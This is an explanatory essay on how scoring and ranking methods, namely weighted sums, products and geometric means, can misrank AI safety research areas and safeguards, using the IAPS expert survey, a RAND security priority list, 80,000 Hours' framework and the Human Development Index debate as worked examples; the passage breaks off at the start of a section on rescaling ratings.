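# How Scoring on Several Criteria Can Misrank AI Safety Interventions

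## How AI safety interventions are scored and ranked

An AI safety intervention is anything someone could fund or do to reduce harm from artificial intelligence, such as a research area, a policy or a technical safeguard. There are many more candidates than there is money or skilled labour to pursue them, so funders and researchers often rate each one on a few criteria, typically how much it matters and how much a grant would advance it. They then combine the ratings into a single score and publish a ranking based on it.

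Multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA) is the study of how to compare options on several criteria at once, and not every scored list meets its standards. The UK government's *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* warns officials not to confuse MCDA with "simple scoring and weighting". The Green Book, the Treasury's manual for appraising public spending, rules out simple scoring and weighting for its "lack of transparency and objectivity". Officials may use proper MCDA to shorten a long list of options, but they must compare the remaining options by cost-benefit analysis. The best-known rankings of AI safety interventions rely on scoring alone, with no cost-benefit analysis afterwards.

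### Who publishes scored lists

The fullest example is *Expert Survey*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked specialists to rate 105 areas of technical research because funders did not know which areas would reduce risk most for each extra dollar. They feared that money would go to the most visible laboratories and to whatever was in fashion. Good overviews of the field already existed, including the 2025 Singapore Consensus, an international statement of research priorities, but none ranked the areas it covered. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) came from a meeting that Singapore convened specifically to drive investment in safety research.

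*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a newer scored list, ranks 68 AI security projects, from a national strategy for deterring theft of AI models to a standard vocabulary for the field. The lead organisations were the research institute RAND and Irregular, a company that sells security testing and audits to AI developers. The paper discloses that several of its recommendations match Irregular's services, and RAND asked independent reviewers to check whether that commercial interest had shaped the results.

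Some similar exercises rank AI risks rather than interventions. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged how severe 24 kinds of AI risk could become, who is vulnerable to them and who should act. MIT's public summary of the study, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, lists dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics among the five most severe. The study did not cover how tractable each risk is, and it suggests a separate expert panel to rate possible remedies. A funder who used the list of risks to decide what to fund would be guessing how tractable each one is.

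Other teams use more criteria or rely less on arithmetic. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) weighs policy options by the harm they would mitigate, their cost, public perception and political viability. It then uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and selects candidate solutions, to find a range of viable options. Schons, in *peregrine report 2025*, describes proposals that senior participants at a retreat stress-tested and prioritised. The results went to the OpenAI Foundation, Coefficient Giving and other funders to help them plan their AI safety portfolios.

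### From a list of options to a ranking

Before interventions can be scored, researchers have to decide which ones to list. O'Brien and colleagues started from a published survey of open problems in language-model safety, consulted about 15 experts and settled on 105 areas in 20 categories. They deliberately left out governance and policy. Gekker and colleagues drew up 60 projects after five interviews, then let workshop participants propose more and merged the duplicates. Both teams had to judge what counts as one item. O'Brien and colleagues' list treats "Datacenter security" as a single item, and also "Debate", a method in which AI models criticise each other's reasoning before a human judge. Respondents to their survey suggested 16 more research directions, but too late for anyone to rate them.

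The usual criteria are importance and tractability. A third, neglectedness, concerns how much effort other people already put in. The IAPS survey has no separate question about neglectedness, although its tractability question is about *additional* money. Gekker and colleagues measured it by counting existing efforts on each project, which two researchers searched for in papers, reports and code repositories.

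The ratings may come from one group or several. Fourteen experts at the security workshop scored importance, and seven others later scored effort in individual interviews. In the IAPS survey, the same respondents rated both criteria, but each saw only the categories they had chosen, so the group of raters differs from one category to the next.

Then the team averages the ratings and puts them through a formula. The one that Gekker and colleagues used for cost-effectiveness is

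cost-effectiveness = importance ÷ (effort × (existing efforts + 1)).

The "+ 1" stands for the new project. If three groups already pursue a goal, a fourth gets credit for a quarter of the goal's value, assuming all four contribute equally.

The team sorts the interventions last, and the ranking depends heavily on which column they sort by. The deterrence strategy ranks first on importance, with 46.89 out of a possible 100, but its cost-effectiveness score is only 0.18. A shared online hub of security guidance has the highest cost-effectiveness score, 2.29, despite scoring just 8.75 on importance. *Introducing AI Security Priorities* (Irregular, 2026) points out that many of the most important priorities are also among the hardest to carry out.

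After the sorting, Gekker and colleagues merged three proposals about sharing information into one entry and added a project ranked eleventh to fill the gap. A project on auditing AI companies ranked second on cost-effectiveness, but it appears only in the published top ten for importance, not in the one for cost-effectiveness. After these changes, the two published top tens share two entries.

### Three formulas and three kinds of scale

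Write *I* for an intervention's importance rating and *T* for its tractability rating. Three formulas cover most of what people do with them.

The **weighted sum** multiplies each rating by a weight and adds the results: *wI* + (1 − *w*)*T*, where *w* is the weight on importance. Each additional criterion adds a term, and the weights still add up to 1.

The **product score** multiplies the ratings, giving *I* × *T*. Any weights are exponents, so the score becomes *I*ᵃ × *T*ᵇ. The cost-effectiveness formula above is also a product score, because dividing by effort is the same as multiplying by effort raised to the power −1.

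The **geometric mean** takes a root of the product score to return it to the original scale. For two criteria it is √(*I* × *T*). Since taking a root never changes which of two positive numbers is larger, the geometric mean ranks interventions in the same order as the unweighted product.

Suppose a funder has three options, each with average ratings between 1 and 5 for importance and ease of progress. Option A is very important but hard to advance, B is middling on both criteria, and C is less important but fairly easy to advance.

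| Option | Importance | Tractability | Weighted sum (equal weights) | Product score | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.0 | 2.0 | 3.50 (1st) | 10.00 (3rd) | 3.16 (3rd) |
| B | 3.4 | 3.4 | 3.40 (2nd) | 11.56 (1st) | 3.40 (1st) |
| C | 2.5 | 4.2 | 3.35 (3rd) | 10.50 (2nd) | 3.24 (2nd) |

Option A ranks first when its ratings are added and last when they are multiplied. In an equal-weight sum, a point of importance always makes up for a lost point of tractability. In a product, the value of a point depends on the other rating, so one more point of tractability would add 5 to A's score, while one more point of importance would add only 2. Among pairs of ratings with the same total, the most even pair has the largest product, which puts lopsided options at a disadvantage. The weights can matter just as much. If the funder puts 70% of the weight on tractability, the weighted sum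 reverses the equal-weight ranking, with C on 3.69, B on 3.40 and A on 2.90. Which formula a funder should use depends on what the ratings mean.

What a rating means depends partly on the type of scale used. An ordinal scale shows only order. Places in a race are ordinal, since the runner who finishes second may be a second or an hour behind the winner. An interval scale has equal steps but an arbitrary zero. Going from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is the same rise as going from 20 to 30, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. A ratio scale, such as dollars or number of deaths, has equal steps and a true zero, so it makes sense to say that one amount is twice another.

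Survey answers that run from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" are ordinal, so whoever turns them into numbers has to choose the spacing. O'Brien and colleagues used 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Gekker and colleagues collected importance ratings from 1 to 5 but converted them to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100 to match the descriptions in their scoring guide. The top answer is therefore worth 25% more than the next one down in the first study and ten times as much in the second.

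### The IAPS survey

O'Brien and colleagues published the average ratings for every area ranked in the IAPS survey, so anyone can rework the list. They invited 515 researchers, starting with first authors from papers that exemplified each of the 105 areas. This ensured that the panel knew the subject, but it also meant that the people rating an area's importance had often built a career on it. Fifty-three took part, about one in ten. Of the 43 who described their background, 84% named machine learning or computer science as their main expertise and 7% named public policy or governance.

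Respondents chose the categories that fitted their expertise and assessed the areas in each, skipping any they did not know. They made 546 assessments in total, an average of roughly ten per person and five per area.

Survey respondents rated their agreement with two statements about each area on a five-point scale with a "don't know" option. The importance statement was that "resolving the core challenges of this sub-area" and implementing the solutions "would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm" from AI. Severe harm meant the loss of more than 100 lives or more than $10 billion in economic impact. The tractability statement was that an additional, targeted investment of about $10 million over the next two years "would lead to significant, measurable advancements" on the area's underlying challenges.

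These two statements fit together less neatly than their labels suggest. The first is about the effect of solving the problem, at whatever cost, while the second is about whether a fixed sum would produce measurable progress, which could fall far short of a solution. An area might therefore get top marks on both even if $10 million paid for only a small fraction of the work. Agreement is also a poor measure of how much an area would reduce the risk. Two respondents may both tick "strongly agree" when one is certain that the area would cut the risk by a tenth and the other is certain that it would cut it by half.

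To rank the areas, O'Brien and colleagues averaged the answers on each criterion and multiplied the two averages to get a "promise score" with a maximum of 25. They multiplied because they believed an area must excel on both criteria to deserve priority.

Before ranking, they dropped the 29 areas with two or fewer ratings on either criterion, leaving 76. The dropped areas were concentrated in a few topics. They included all 24 areas under fairness, accountability, ethics, privacy and safety in systems other than language models; four of the seven areas on how language models learn in context, reason and scale; and evaluations of whether AI can automate AI research. These areas have no score rather than a low one, which a reader who sees only the ranked table could easily miss.

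The top five were as follows, with the number of raters in brackets.

| Rank | Research area | Promise score | Importance | Tractability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Emergence and task-specific scaling patterns | 21.25 | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) |
| 2 | Evaluations for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers | 20.22 | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) |
| 3 | Evaluating deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 20.19 | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) |
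| 4 | Oversight and monitoring of LLM-agents | 19.70 | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) |
| 5 | Cyber evaluations | 19.13 | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) |

The first area covers forecasting which abilities will appear as models grow. The second, third and fifth cover testing models for dangerous abilities, and the fourth covers tools for tracking AI agents (language models that carry out tasks on their own). "Optimization and loss landscape analysis", a branch of deep-learning theory, ranks last with 4.67. Second and third place differ by 0.03 on a scale that runs to 25, and most of the leading areas had three or four raters, so small errors could change the order at the top of the list.

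O'Brien and colleagues say that they limited their fifteen "most promising" areas to those averaging at least 4 on both criteria, but two of the fifteen don't meet that rule. Number 11, on safety in multi-agent interactions, has a tractability of 3.86, and number 12, on how language models reason, has 3.50. The published fifteen are the areas with the highest promise scores. Applying the stated rule to the published table also gives fifteen areas, but it replaces those two with numbers 16 and 19, on communication protocols between agents and on aligning AI with plural values. Number 12 also appears in a separate table of areas whose importance most exceeds their tractability. That second table is a sensible addition, since it includes areas such as "Access control and interface hardening", which has an importance of 4.75 but ranks only 44th because its tractability is 2.75.

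O'Brien and colleagues say they had hoped for more respondents and that coverage was uneven. They ask readers to treat the results as "directional". Because responses were anonymous, they could not check whether experts favoured their own fields. They also acknowledge that a $10 million, two-year test may count against slow or expensive research.

Despite these caveats, they propose that Congress and agencies such as the National Science Foundation consider funding the most promising areas directly. They also say dangerous-capability evaluations have "strong expert consensus", although no more than four people rated any of the three in the top five.

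The ratings are also dated. The survey ran from 21 December 2024 to 4 March 2025, and O'Brien and colleagues noted at publication that reasoning models had already raised new problems. The table is a good example of the method, but not a reliable guide to what experts think now.

### Two ways a ranking can mislead

A ranking can mislead, first, if its order doesn't match the quantity it represents. For a funder, that quantity is harm prevented per dollar, which is close to how O'Brien and colleagues describe their own aim. The ranking is then misleading if it places one intervention above another when the next dollar would prevent more harm if it went to the lower one. The damage depends on how much the two differ in value. Swapping two interventions of nearly equal value makes little difference even if they are ten places apart, but funding an area that does a tenth as much good as the one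 ranked next to it wastes most of the grant.

A ranking can also mislead when its order depends partly on arbitrary choices, such as numbering survey answers from 1 to 5 instead of from 0 to 4, or adding a third option that nobody means to fund. A funder can argue for giving tractability more weight than importance, but neither of these choices is a reason to fund one area over another.

A ranking can be inaccurate even if it doesn't depend on arbitrary scoring choices, and the reverse is also possible. For example, fifty experts who share a blind spot could produce a ranking that stays the same under every formula but still directs money to the wrong research areas. Dependence on arbitrary choices is much easier to detect than inaccuracy, because anyone with the published table can renumber the answers or delete a row and sort again. No one can look up how much harm a research area has prevented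 per dollar, so readers have to judge a ranking's accuracy from indirect evidence, such as how much the raters agree and whether the formula suits the questions they were asked.

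## When adding or multiplying the criteria is justified

Adding two ratings can be justified when each criterion is a separate source of value, and multiplying them can be justified when each criterion scales the other, so that a high rating on one is worth little if the other is low.

### What a weighted sum assumes

The weighted sum is the standard formula in MCDA, but it is valid only if the criteria meet the condition of mutual preferential independence, which the decision analysts Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa made central to the field in the 1970s. According to the Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), which advises British civil servants, this means that the trade-off between any two criteria must not depend on how an option performs on a third. As a practical test, the guide advises analysts not to ignore people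 who hesitate to state a preference and answer "it depends", because they may have found a violation.

Suppose a funder rates safeguards against AI misuse on three criteria: the share of attacks a safeguard stops where developers install it, the share of developers who would install it, and how much other researchers would learn from the work. If attackers target all developers equally, raising the first figure from 20% to 60% stops 36 more attacks in every hundred when 90% of developers would install the safeguard, two more when 5% would, and none when nobody would. In the last case, the funder should not give up any learning for the improvement. How much learning the funder should give up depends on adoption, so no choice of weights will make a sum of the three ratings correct.

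Averaging can produce a large error even with two criteria. A safeguard that is 100% effective but that nobody will adopt averages 50%. A safeguard with 40% effectiveness and 40% adoption averages 40% and ranks lower, yet it stops 16% of attacks while the first stops none.

When scores are added, enough of one quality makes up for a complete lack of another, which analysts call compensation. This is sometimes justified. If a grant would train new researchers and also produce a useful tool, a better tool can make up for fewer researchers, because the funder gets the two benefits separately. A sensible score for the safeguards would multiply effectiveness by adoption, because a safeguard has to be in place and work, and then add the value of what researchers learn.

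The Government Analysis Function suggests revising the criteria before trying a more complicated formula. The funder could replace effectiveness and adoption with a single criterion, attacks stopped across the whole industry, and go back to adding. The funder could also set a minimum for each criterion and remove any option that falls short before scoring the rest. "Outranking" methods are designed for cases where strength on one criterion may not make up for weakness on another, but they only rank the options, so a funder cannot use them to judge value for money.

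None of this helps if nobody rated the missing quality. Respondents to the IAPS survey rated importance on the assumption that someone would implement an area's solutions. An area could therefore get top marks for importance even if developers would ignore its results. The tractability question would not reveal this problem either, because it is about research progress.

The survey has only two criteria, so the trade-off between them can't depend on a third. Adding the two ratings would still mean trading one criterion for the other at the same rate in every research area, however promising.

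### Where multiplication is exact

The best argument for multiplying comes from units. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, published by a careers advice organisation, splits the good done by an extra dollar into three factors. They are importance (which 80,000 Hours calls scale), tractability (solvability) and neglectedness:

good done ÷ extra dollar =
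(good done ÷ % of problem solved)
× (% of problem solved ÷ % increase in resources)
× (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollar).

Multiplying the criteria cancels the percentage of the problem solved and the percentage increase in resources, because each appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator. This leaves good done per extra dollar.

For example, take a problem that receives $20 million a year and would kill 10,000 people if nobody solved it. Doubling the spending would solve 5% of it, and each percentage point solved saves the same number of lives. Importance is then 100 lives per percentage point. Tractability is 0.05 percentage points for each 1% increase in spending, and a 1% increase costs $200,000. Multiplying gives 100 × 0.05 ÷ $200,000, or one life saved per $40,000. A direct calculation gives the same result, since another $20 million saves 5% of 10,000 lives, which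 is 500 lives at $40,000 each.

Multiplication is exact here partly because every factor is on a ratio scale. Twice the importance means twice as many lives, and zero tractability means no progress. Counting lives in thousands would divide every score by the same number and not change the ranking.

The factors must also fit together, with each one defined in terms of the next. Someone who rates the importance of preventing all AI-enabled cybercrime, but the neglectedness of work on AI-written phishing emails, is scoring two different problems. 80,000 Hours warns that using different definitions for scale and neglectedness will distort the results. It also revised its definition of solvability to make the factors fit. In *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems*, it calls the result "mathematically clean", but admits that solvability is still difficult to score.

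The two IAPS questions resemble a shorter version of the same identity. It needs no neglectedness term, because it measures tractability per $10 million rather than per percentage increase in resources:

harm prevented ÷ $10 million =
(harm prevented ÷ share of problem solved)
× (share of problem solved ÷ $10 million).

If respondents had estimated those two quantities, their product would be the harm that a $10 million grant prevents. They gave levels of agreement instead, which have no units to cancel. O'Brien and colleagues argue for multiplying on the grounds that an area must excel on both criteria to deserve priority, but that is a judgement about what funders should want, and it does not make the promise score a measure of harm prevented.

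### Is neglectedness a separate factor?

People often object that the three-factor identity is circular, because anyone who knows all three factors can already work out what an extra dollar achieves and has no reason to split the estimate up. A direct estimate is often simpler. If a trial shows that a $1 million monitoring programme prevents ten deaths, a funder can compare it with other programmes without finding out how much the world spends on monitoring.

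The main defence of combining criteria is practical. Most people couldn't say how much good another $1,000 of AI safety research would do, but they may have a better idea of how valuable a solution would be, what doubling the field might achieve and how much money it gets now. They can also check each of those answers separately.

Another complaint is that some scorecards mix definitions. Many people understand tractability as the share of a problem that a given sum of money would solve. On that definition, importance times tractability is already the good done per dollar, so also multiplying by neglectedness would count crowding twice.

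Even with the 80,000 Hours definitions, raters can judge tractability and neglectedness separately only if returns diminish in a particular way. Let *R* be the resources a problem already receives and *p*(*R*) the share of it they solve. An extra dollar solves a further share *p*′(*R*), the slope of *p* at *R*. The framework writes this share as the product of tractability, *R* × *p*′(*R*), and neglectedness, 1/*R*.

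- **Logarithmic returns.** If *p*(*R*) = *k* ln *R*, the slope is *k*/*R* and tractability is the constant *k*. Doubling the money solves the same share of the problem whether spending goes from $1 million to $2 million or from $100 million to $200 million. A rater can judge tractability without knowing how crowded the field is.
- **Constant returns.** If *p*(*R*) = *cR*, an extra dollar always solves *c*, and crowding is irrelevant. Tractability is then *cR*, which grows with spending and exactly cancels the 1/*R*.

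A rater who overlooks this can make a large mistake. For example, two equally important problems might each shrink by 1% of their original size for every $1 million spent, while one receives $1 million a year and the other $50 million. The next dollar would do the same good on either problem. But if the rater thinks they look equally easy and gives them the same tractability, the formula gives the neglected problem a score 50 times higher.

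80,000 Hours argues that returns usually diminish, because people take the best opportunities first, and that they most likely diminish logarithmically. It adds that returns might increase at very small scales. Other exceptions are likely. A vaccine does almost no good until it is finished, so the money that completes it matters at least as much as the money that starts it. Early research can make later research more productive by showing where the easy gains are. A very large problem can absorb a lot of money before the easy gains run out. A funder has to investigate whether any of these exceptions applies to a particular problem.

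The formula fails when spending is zero, because a percentage increase from zero is undefined. Dividing importance by spending makes any unfunded problem look infinitely promising, and people can create unfunded problems by defining them narrowly. Poverty receives a lot of money, but "the poverty of one particular person who gets no aid" receives none, even if that person is no cheaper to help than anyone else. 80,000 Hours limits this distortion by assuming that every problem gets at least $1 million unless a comprehensive search shows otherwise. The "+ 1" in the cost-effectiveness formula from the AI security ranking also prevents division by zero, and it applies the same rate of diminishing returns to every project.

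### Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying

Although its three factors multiply, 80,000 Hours tells readers to add the scores. This is consistent, because the scores are logarithmic: two extra points mean ten times as much. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms,

log(*I* × *T*) = log *I* + log *T*,

and a larger positive number always has a larger logarithm. Ranking interventions by the product of their positive scores therefore gives the same order as ranking them by the sum of the logarithms.

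On the 80,000 Hours scale, a problem that receives $100 million a year scores 6 for neglectedness and one that receives $1 million scores 10. Suppose both score 4 for tractability, but the first scores 10 for importance and the second scores 8. Their totals are 20 and 22. The second problem is a tenth as important but gets a hundredth of the money, so an extra dollar does ten times as much good there, which matches its two-point lead. 80,000 Hours is reasonably confident in a difference only when it reaches four points, or a factor of 100, and treats a gap of three points or less as a close call.

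Whether to add or multiply therefore depends on what a point on each scale represents. An intervention rated 5 for importance and 1 for tractability ranks above one rated 2 and 3 if the ratings are added (6 to 5), but below it if they are multiplied (5 to 6).

| Ratings | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|
| (5, 1) | 6 | 5 |
| (2, 3) | 5 | 6 |

If the ratings are amounts on a ratio scale, multiplying them is correct, and the second intervention does 20% more good than the first. If each point stands for a tenfold increase, adding them is correct, and the first intervention does ten times as much good as the second. Levels of agreement fit neither description, and the interventions' ranking can depend on which numbers are assigned to the answers.

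### The case for geometric means

People who score options for charities often use weighted averages, and some have proposed switching to weighted geometric means for the same reason as in the adoption example. A weighted average can put a country with no cases of a disease at the top of a list of places to treat it, if the country scores well on ease of working there and on the absence of other charities. With a geometric mean, a zero on any criterion makes the whole score zero.

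Supporters of using a geometric mean accept that it has limits. A score of zero has to mean that the quality is completely absent. If an analyst has rescaled the ratings so that the worst option gets 0, the geometric mean eliminates that option merely for coming last. It also cannot handle negative numbers, which matters for any intervention that might do net harm. And it makes little sense where one strength can make up for the lack of another, as with a book that is exciting but not funny.

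A common argument for adding is that geometric means are more vulnerable to mistakes. Suppose an intervention deserves ratings of 5 and 2, but an error turns the 2 into a 1. The sum falls from 7 to 6, a loss of 14%. The product falls from 10 to 5, and its square root, the geometric mean, falls by 29%. Because one mistakenly low rating could push a good option far down the ranking, some modellers prefer to add when the data are poor. Others answer that it may be right for one factor to dominate the result.

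The risk of error is a good reason to check low ratings carefully before eliminating an intervention, but it does not mean that high effectiveness can make up for low adoption.

There is also a case for dropping the weights when the criteria are real quantities, such as the number of people at risk and the probability of success, because their unweighted product is the expected number of people helped. Raising the number of people to the power 0.3 because importance has a 30% weight gives a result that is no longer a number of people. Weighting a product makes sense for expressing preferences, but not for estimating impact.

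### How much the formula changes the IAPS ranking

The difference between a sum and a product has an exact form:

*I* × *T* = ((*I* + *T*) ÷ 2)² − ((*I* − *T*) ÷ 2)².

The first term depends only on the sum of the two ratings. The second is a penalty for the gap between them. Three areas in the IAPS table have the same sum, so the penalty alone determines their order.

| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Sum | Gap penalty | Promise score | Rank by product |
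|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous monitoring, advanced threat detection and incident response | 3.86 | 3.71 | 7.57 | 0.01 | 14.33 | 33rd |
| Datacenter security | 4.14 | 3.43 | 7.57 | 0.13 | 14.20 | 34th |
| Supply chain integrity and secure development | 4.57 | 3.00 | 7.57 | 0.62 | 13.71 | 41st |

The sums, the penalties and the following comparison are our calculations from the table O'Brien and colleagues published. Ranked by sum, all three areas tie for 33rd place, which moves supply chain integrity up eight places. "Access control and interface hardening" also rises eight places, from 44th to a tie for 36th. No other area rises more than four places. If tied areas share the higher position, no area falls more than two places, and the same eight areas lead both lists.

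The formula makes little difference because most areas have similar ratings on the two criteria. A one-point gap between the two ratings lowers an area's score by only 0.25 on a scale that runs to 25. Supply chain integrity drops eight places after losing 0.62 points only because scores in the middle of the table are so close together.

A funder who cares about security infrastructure should worry more about how the tractability question is worded than about whether to add or multiply the scores. O'Brien and colleagues still recommend coordinated initiatives on supply chain integrity, costing more than $10 million over two to five years. A funder with $100 million needs a different tractability rating, which neither adding nor multiplying can provide.

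### The Human Development Index

The United Nations changed the formula for one of its best-known rankings in 2010, and the argument that followed shows what a product can imply without anyone having intended it. The Human Development Index (HDI) combines life expectancy, schooling and income, each rescaled to make the three comparable. Anand (2018), in *Recasting Human Development Measures*, sets out the old formula, an arithmetic mean, and the geometric mean that replaced it. With *L* for life expectancy, *S* for schooling and *Y* for income, they are:

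old HDI = (*L* + *S* + *Y*) ÷ 3

new HDI = *L*^⅓ × *S*^⅓ × *Y*^⅓

In *What the New HDI tells us about Africa*, Rodríguez (2010), then head of research at the office that produces the index, defended its new formula. The formula was meant to introduce "imperfect substitutability", which Rodríguez explained to mean that the less a country has of something, the more it benefits from an improvement. Under the old formula, a country's starting point made no difference.

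Martin Ravallion, then a World Bank economist, objected to the trade-offs the new formula implied. Any index that combines income with life expectancy prices a year of life at the extra income needed to keep the index constant if life expectancy fell by a year. VoxEU's *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* points out that the UN's reports had never explicitly discussed these prices. *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* (Ravallion 2012) found that the 2010 formula greatly reduced the weight on longevity in poor countries relative to rich ones and valued extra schooling at many times its economic return.

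In the old index, an equal rise in *Y* offset a small fall in *L*. In the new one, the rise needed is *Y*/*L* times the fall. For an invented poor country with *L* = 0.5 and *Y* = 0.2, that is 0.4 times the fall, and for an invented rich country with *L* = 0.8 and *Y* = 0.9, it is about 1.1 times. The new formula was supposed to give more credit for improving whatever a country lacks. Poor countries tend to lack income most, so income became more valuable there relative to years of life.

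Other critics complained that the change made Africa look worse than it should. Rodríguez answered that people should judge a method by its principles, not by which region it favours. *Human Development Index Debate Round 2* (2010), a rejoinder from New York University's Development Research Institute, recalculated the index with both formulas on the same data. The switch alone substantially lowered the scores of low-HDI countries, most of all in sub-Saharan Africa. This confirms the effect but doesn't settle whether the old scores were too high or the new ones are too low.

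Rodríguez replied to the criticism about the price of life that the index measures people's capabilities, not the intrinsic value of its components. Extra income adds almost nothing to capabilities in a rich country, so its contribution in a poor one looks huge by comparison. Rodríguez also complained that the critics had offered no principled alternative. Ravallion's 2012 paper did propose another index, but it had problems too. *The 'Troubling Tradeoffs' Paradox and a Resolution* found that the kind of index Ravallion preferred has more sensible trade-offs, while the HDI produces more sensible rankings. A plausible ranking is therefore weak evidence that the formula behind it makes sensible trade-offs.

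The same objection applies to the promise score, because O'Brien and colleagues chose to multiply the ratings for much the same reason as the UN. For access control, rated 4.75 for importance and 2.75 for tractability, their formula treats 0.1 points of tractability as worth 0.17 points of importance. For "Retrieval-augmented pre-training", rated 2.60 and 3.75, it treats the same 0.1 points as worth only 0.07. Nobody asked the respondents whether they agreed with these trade-offs. Their agreement would not be needed if the ratings were real quantities, because the trade-offs would then follow from calculating the harm prevented per dollar.

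### When interventions depend on each other

Even a perfect formula for scoring individual interventions can lead a funder to choose a bad set, because it treats each intervention's value as independent of what else gets funded. This is often wrong for safeguards, since two of them may catch the same failures.

Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts to misuse an AI model, and a developer can afford two of three equally expensive safeguards. Filter A would stop 600 attempts. Filter B would stop 550, including 500 that A would also stop. Filter C would stop only 300, all of which A would miss.

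| Choice | Sum of separate scores | Attempts actually stopped |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1,150 | 650 |
| A and C | 900 | 900 |

A ranked list puts A first, B second and C third, so a developer who chooses the top two stops 650 attempts instead of 900. The separate scores for A and B add up to 1,150, which is more attempts than the attackers made, because 500 attempts are counted twice. The correct total is 600 + 550 − 500 = 650. Rating B by itself, however carefully, would not reveal this overlap.

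Interventions can also depend on each other. A test that detects dangerous abilities prevents little harm if developers release models that fail it, and a rule against releasing dangerous models is hard to apply without a test. Rated separately, both could rank near the bottom, and a funder would reject a pair that works well together.

The top of the IAPS ranking may involve both kinds of dependence. O'Brien and colleagues count six of the ten highest-scoring areas as centred on better evaluations of dangerous capabilities. "Cyber evaluations" ranks fifth and "Quantifying cyber threats from advanced capabilities" ranks ninth, and one strong research team might make progress on both. Costs can depend on each other too. Five respondents who favoured evaluation work named a lack of money for top talent as its main bottleneck. If six grants went to evaluation work at once, the recipients could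 compete for the same few people. Respondents judged what $10 million would do for a single area, so the survey doesn't measure the effect of spending $60 million across six related areas.

The Government Analysis Function's guide recommends that a funder who can choose several options rank them by the ratio of benefit to cost and work down the list until the money runs out. This requires measuring benefits on a ratio scale, with zero set at a level of performance that deserves no investment. Software can apply simple rules, such as excluding one option if another is already in the set. But the guide says no method can represent every complex relationship between options, so decision-makers still need to discuss them.

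One improvement is to rescore the remaining options after each choice. Once the developer has chosen filter A, filter B would stop 50 more attempts and filter C would stop 300, so C comes next. This handles overlap well but can miss interventions that only work together, since neither looks valuable until the other is in place. 80,000 Hours makes the related point that one person can focus their career on one or two problems, but a large group should usually spread across more problems and ask in which direction to shift its current allocation.

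### Asking experts for combinations

Another approach is to ask experts about whole sets. An early example is the survey by Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*. They invited 303 specialists in AI safety, critical infrastructure, democracy, discrimination, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Of these, 76 completed the survey and another 29 started but did not finish it.

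Respondents considered 27 measures that AI developers could take, such as audits, staged releases and protections for whistleblowers. They rated on a five-point scale how much they agreed that each measure would effectively reduce each of four risks drawn from the EU's AI Act. They then chose the ten measures they thought would work best together. Uuk and colleagues told them to assume that the law required every measure, that developers carried it out well and that a competent regulator oversaw it. Like the IAPS importance statement, these instructions remove the problem of adoption from the ratings. Uuk and colleagues acknowledge that this may make the measures look more effective than they would be.

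Several measures did well on both questions. Nearly two-thirds of respondents put independent pre-release audits in their top ten, and between 62% and 87% agreed that these audits would be effective, depending on the risk. Agreement ranged from 70% to 91% for reporting safety incidents and sharing security information, and from 70% to 86% for pre-release risk assessments. Whistleblower protections also ranked highly on both questions.

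A ban on high-stakes uses ranked higher in combinations than it did alone. Two measures that give vetted outside researchers access to models ranked lower. Transparency about how companies make decisions and restrictions on fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) also ranked somewhat lower. Overlap could explain part of this, since someone who has already chosen independent audits may see less need for outside researchers to examine the same models. Uuk and colleagues suggest that some measures may add less when combined with others, but they warn that the changes in rank could also reflect inconsistent answers to a long and complex survey.

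The two lists could differ even if no measure affected any other. One is based on how many people agreed that a measure would work against a particular risk, and the other on how many preferred it to at least 17 alternatives. A measure that everyone mildly supports would rank high on the first list and low on the second.

The comments Uuk and colleagues collected are clearer evidence that the measures depend on each other. Before the main survey, 15 people at a conference rated a longer list of 37 measures, and no measure was rated "extremely effective" by a majority. One participant wrote that third-party audits are powerful only if someone has defined acceptable risk and will stop the release of models that fail. Attendees concluded that reducing the risks would take a portfolio of complementary measures.

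Counting how often each measure appears in people's top tens still doesn't identify the best combination. Suppose 100 experts each choose two safeguards. Half choose filter A and the other half choose filter B, because they all think having both would be redundant. For their second choice, each group splits evenly among the same five other measures. Filters A and B then get 50 votes each and every other measure gets 20, so the two most popular safeguards are a pair no expert chose. To avoid this, researchers have to report which measures people chose together, or ask them to compare a few complete packages. People can't compare every possible package, since there are more than 8.4 million ways to choose ten measures from 27.

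## How the rating scale changes the ranking

All the calculations so far have used the numbers the survey team assigned to its answers. Those numbers are arbitrary. "Strongly agree" could be a 4 or a 100 instead of a 5, and a different choice can change how the interventions rank even if the answers stay the same. Sums and products are sensitive to different changes in the numbers, so how easily the ranking changes depends on the formula.

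### Changes that leave the order intact

Suppose an analyst adds a constant *c* to every importance rating. In a weighted sum, every option gains the same amount:

*w*(*I* + *c*) + (1 − *w*)*T* = *wI* + (1 − *w*)*T* + *wc*.

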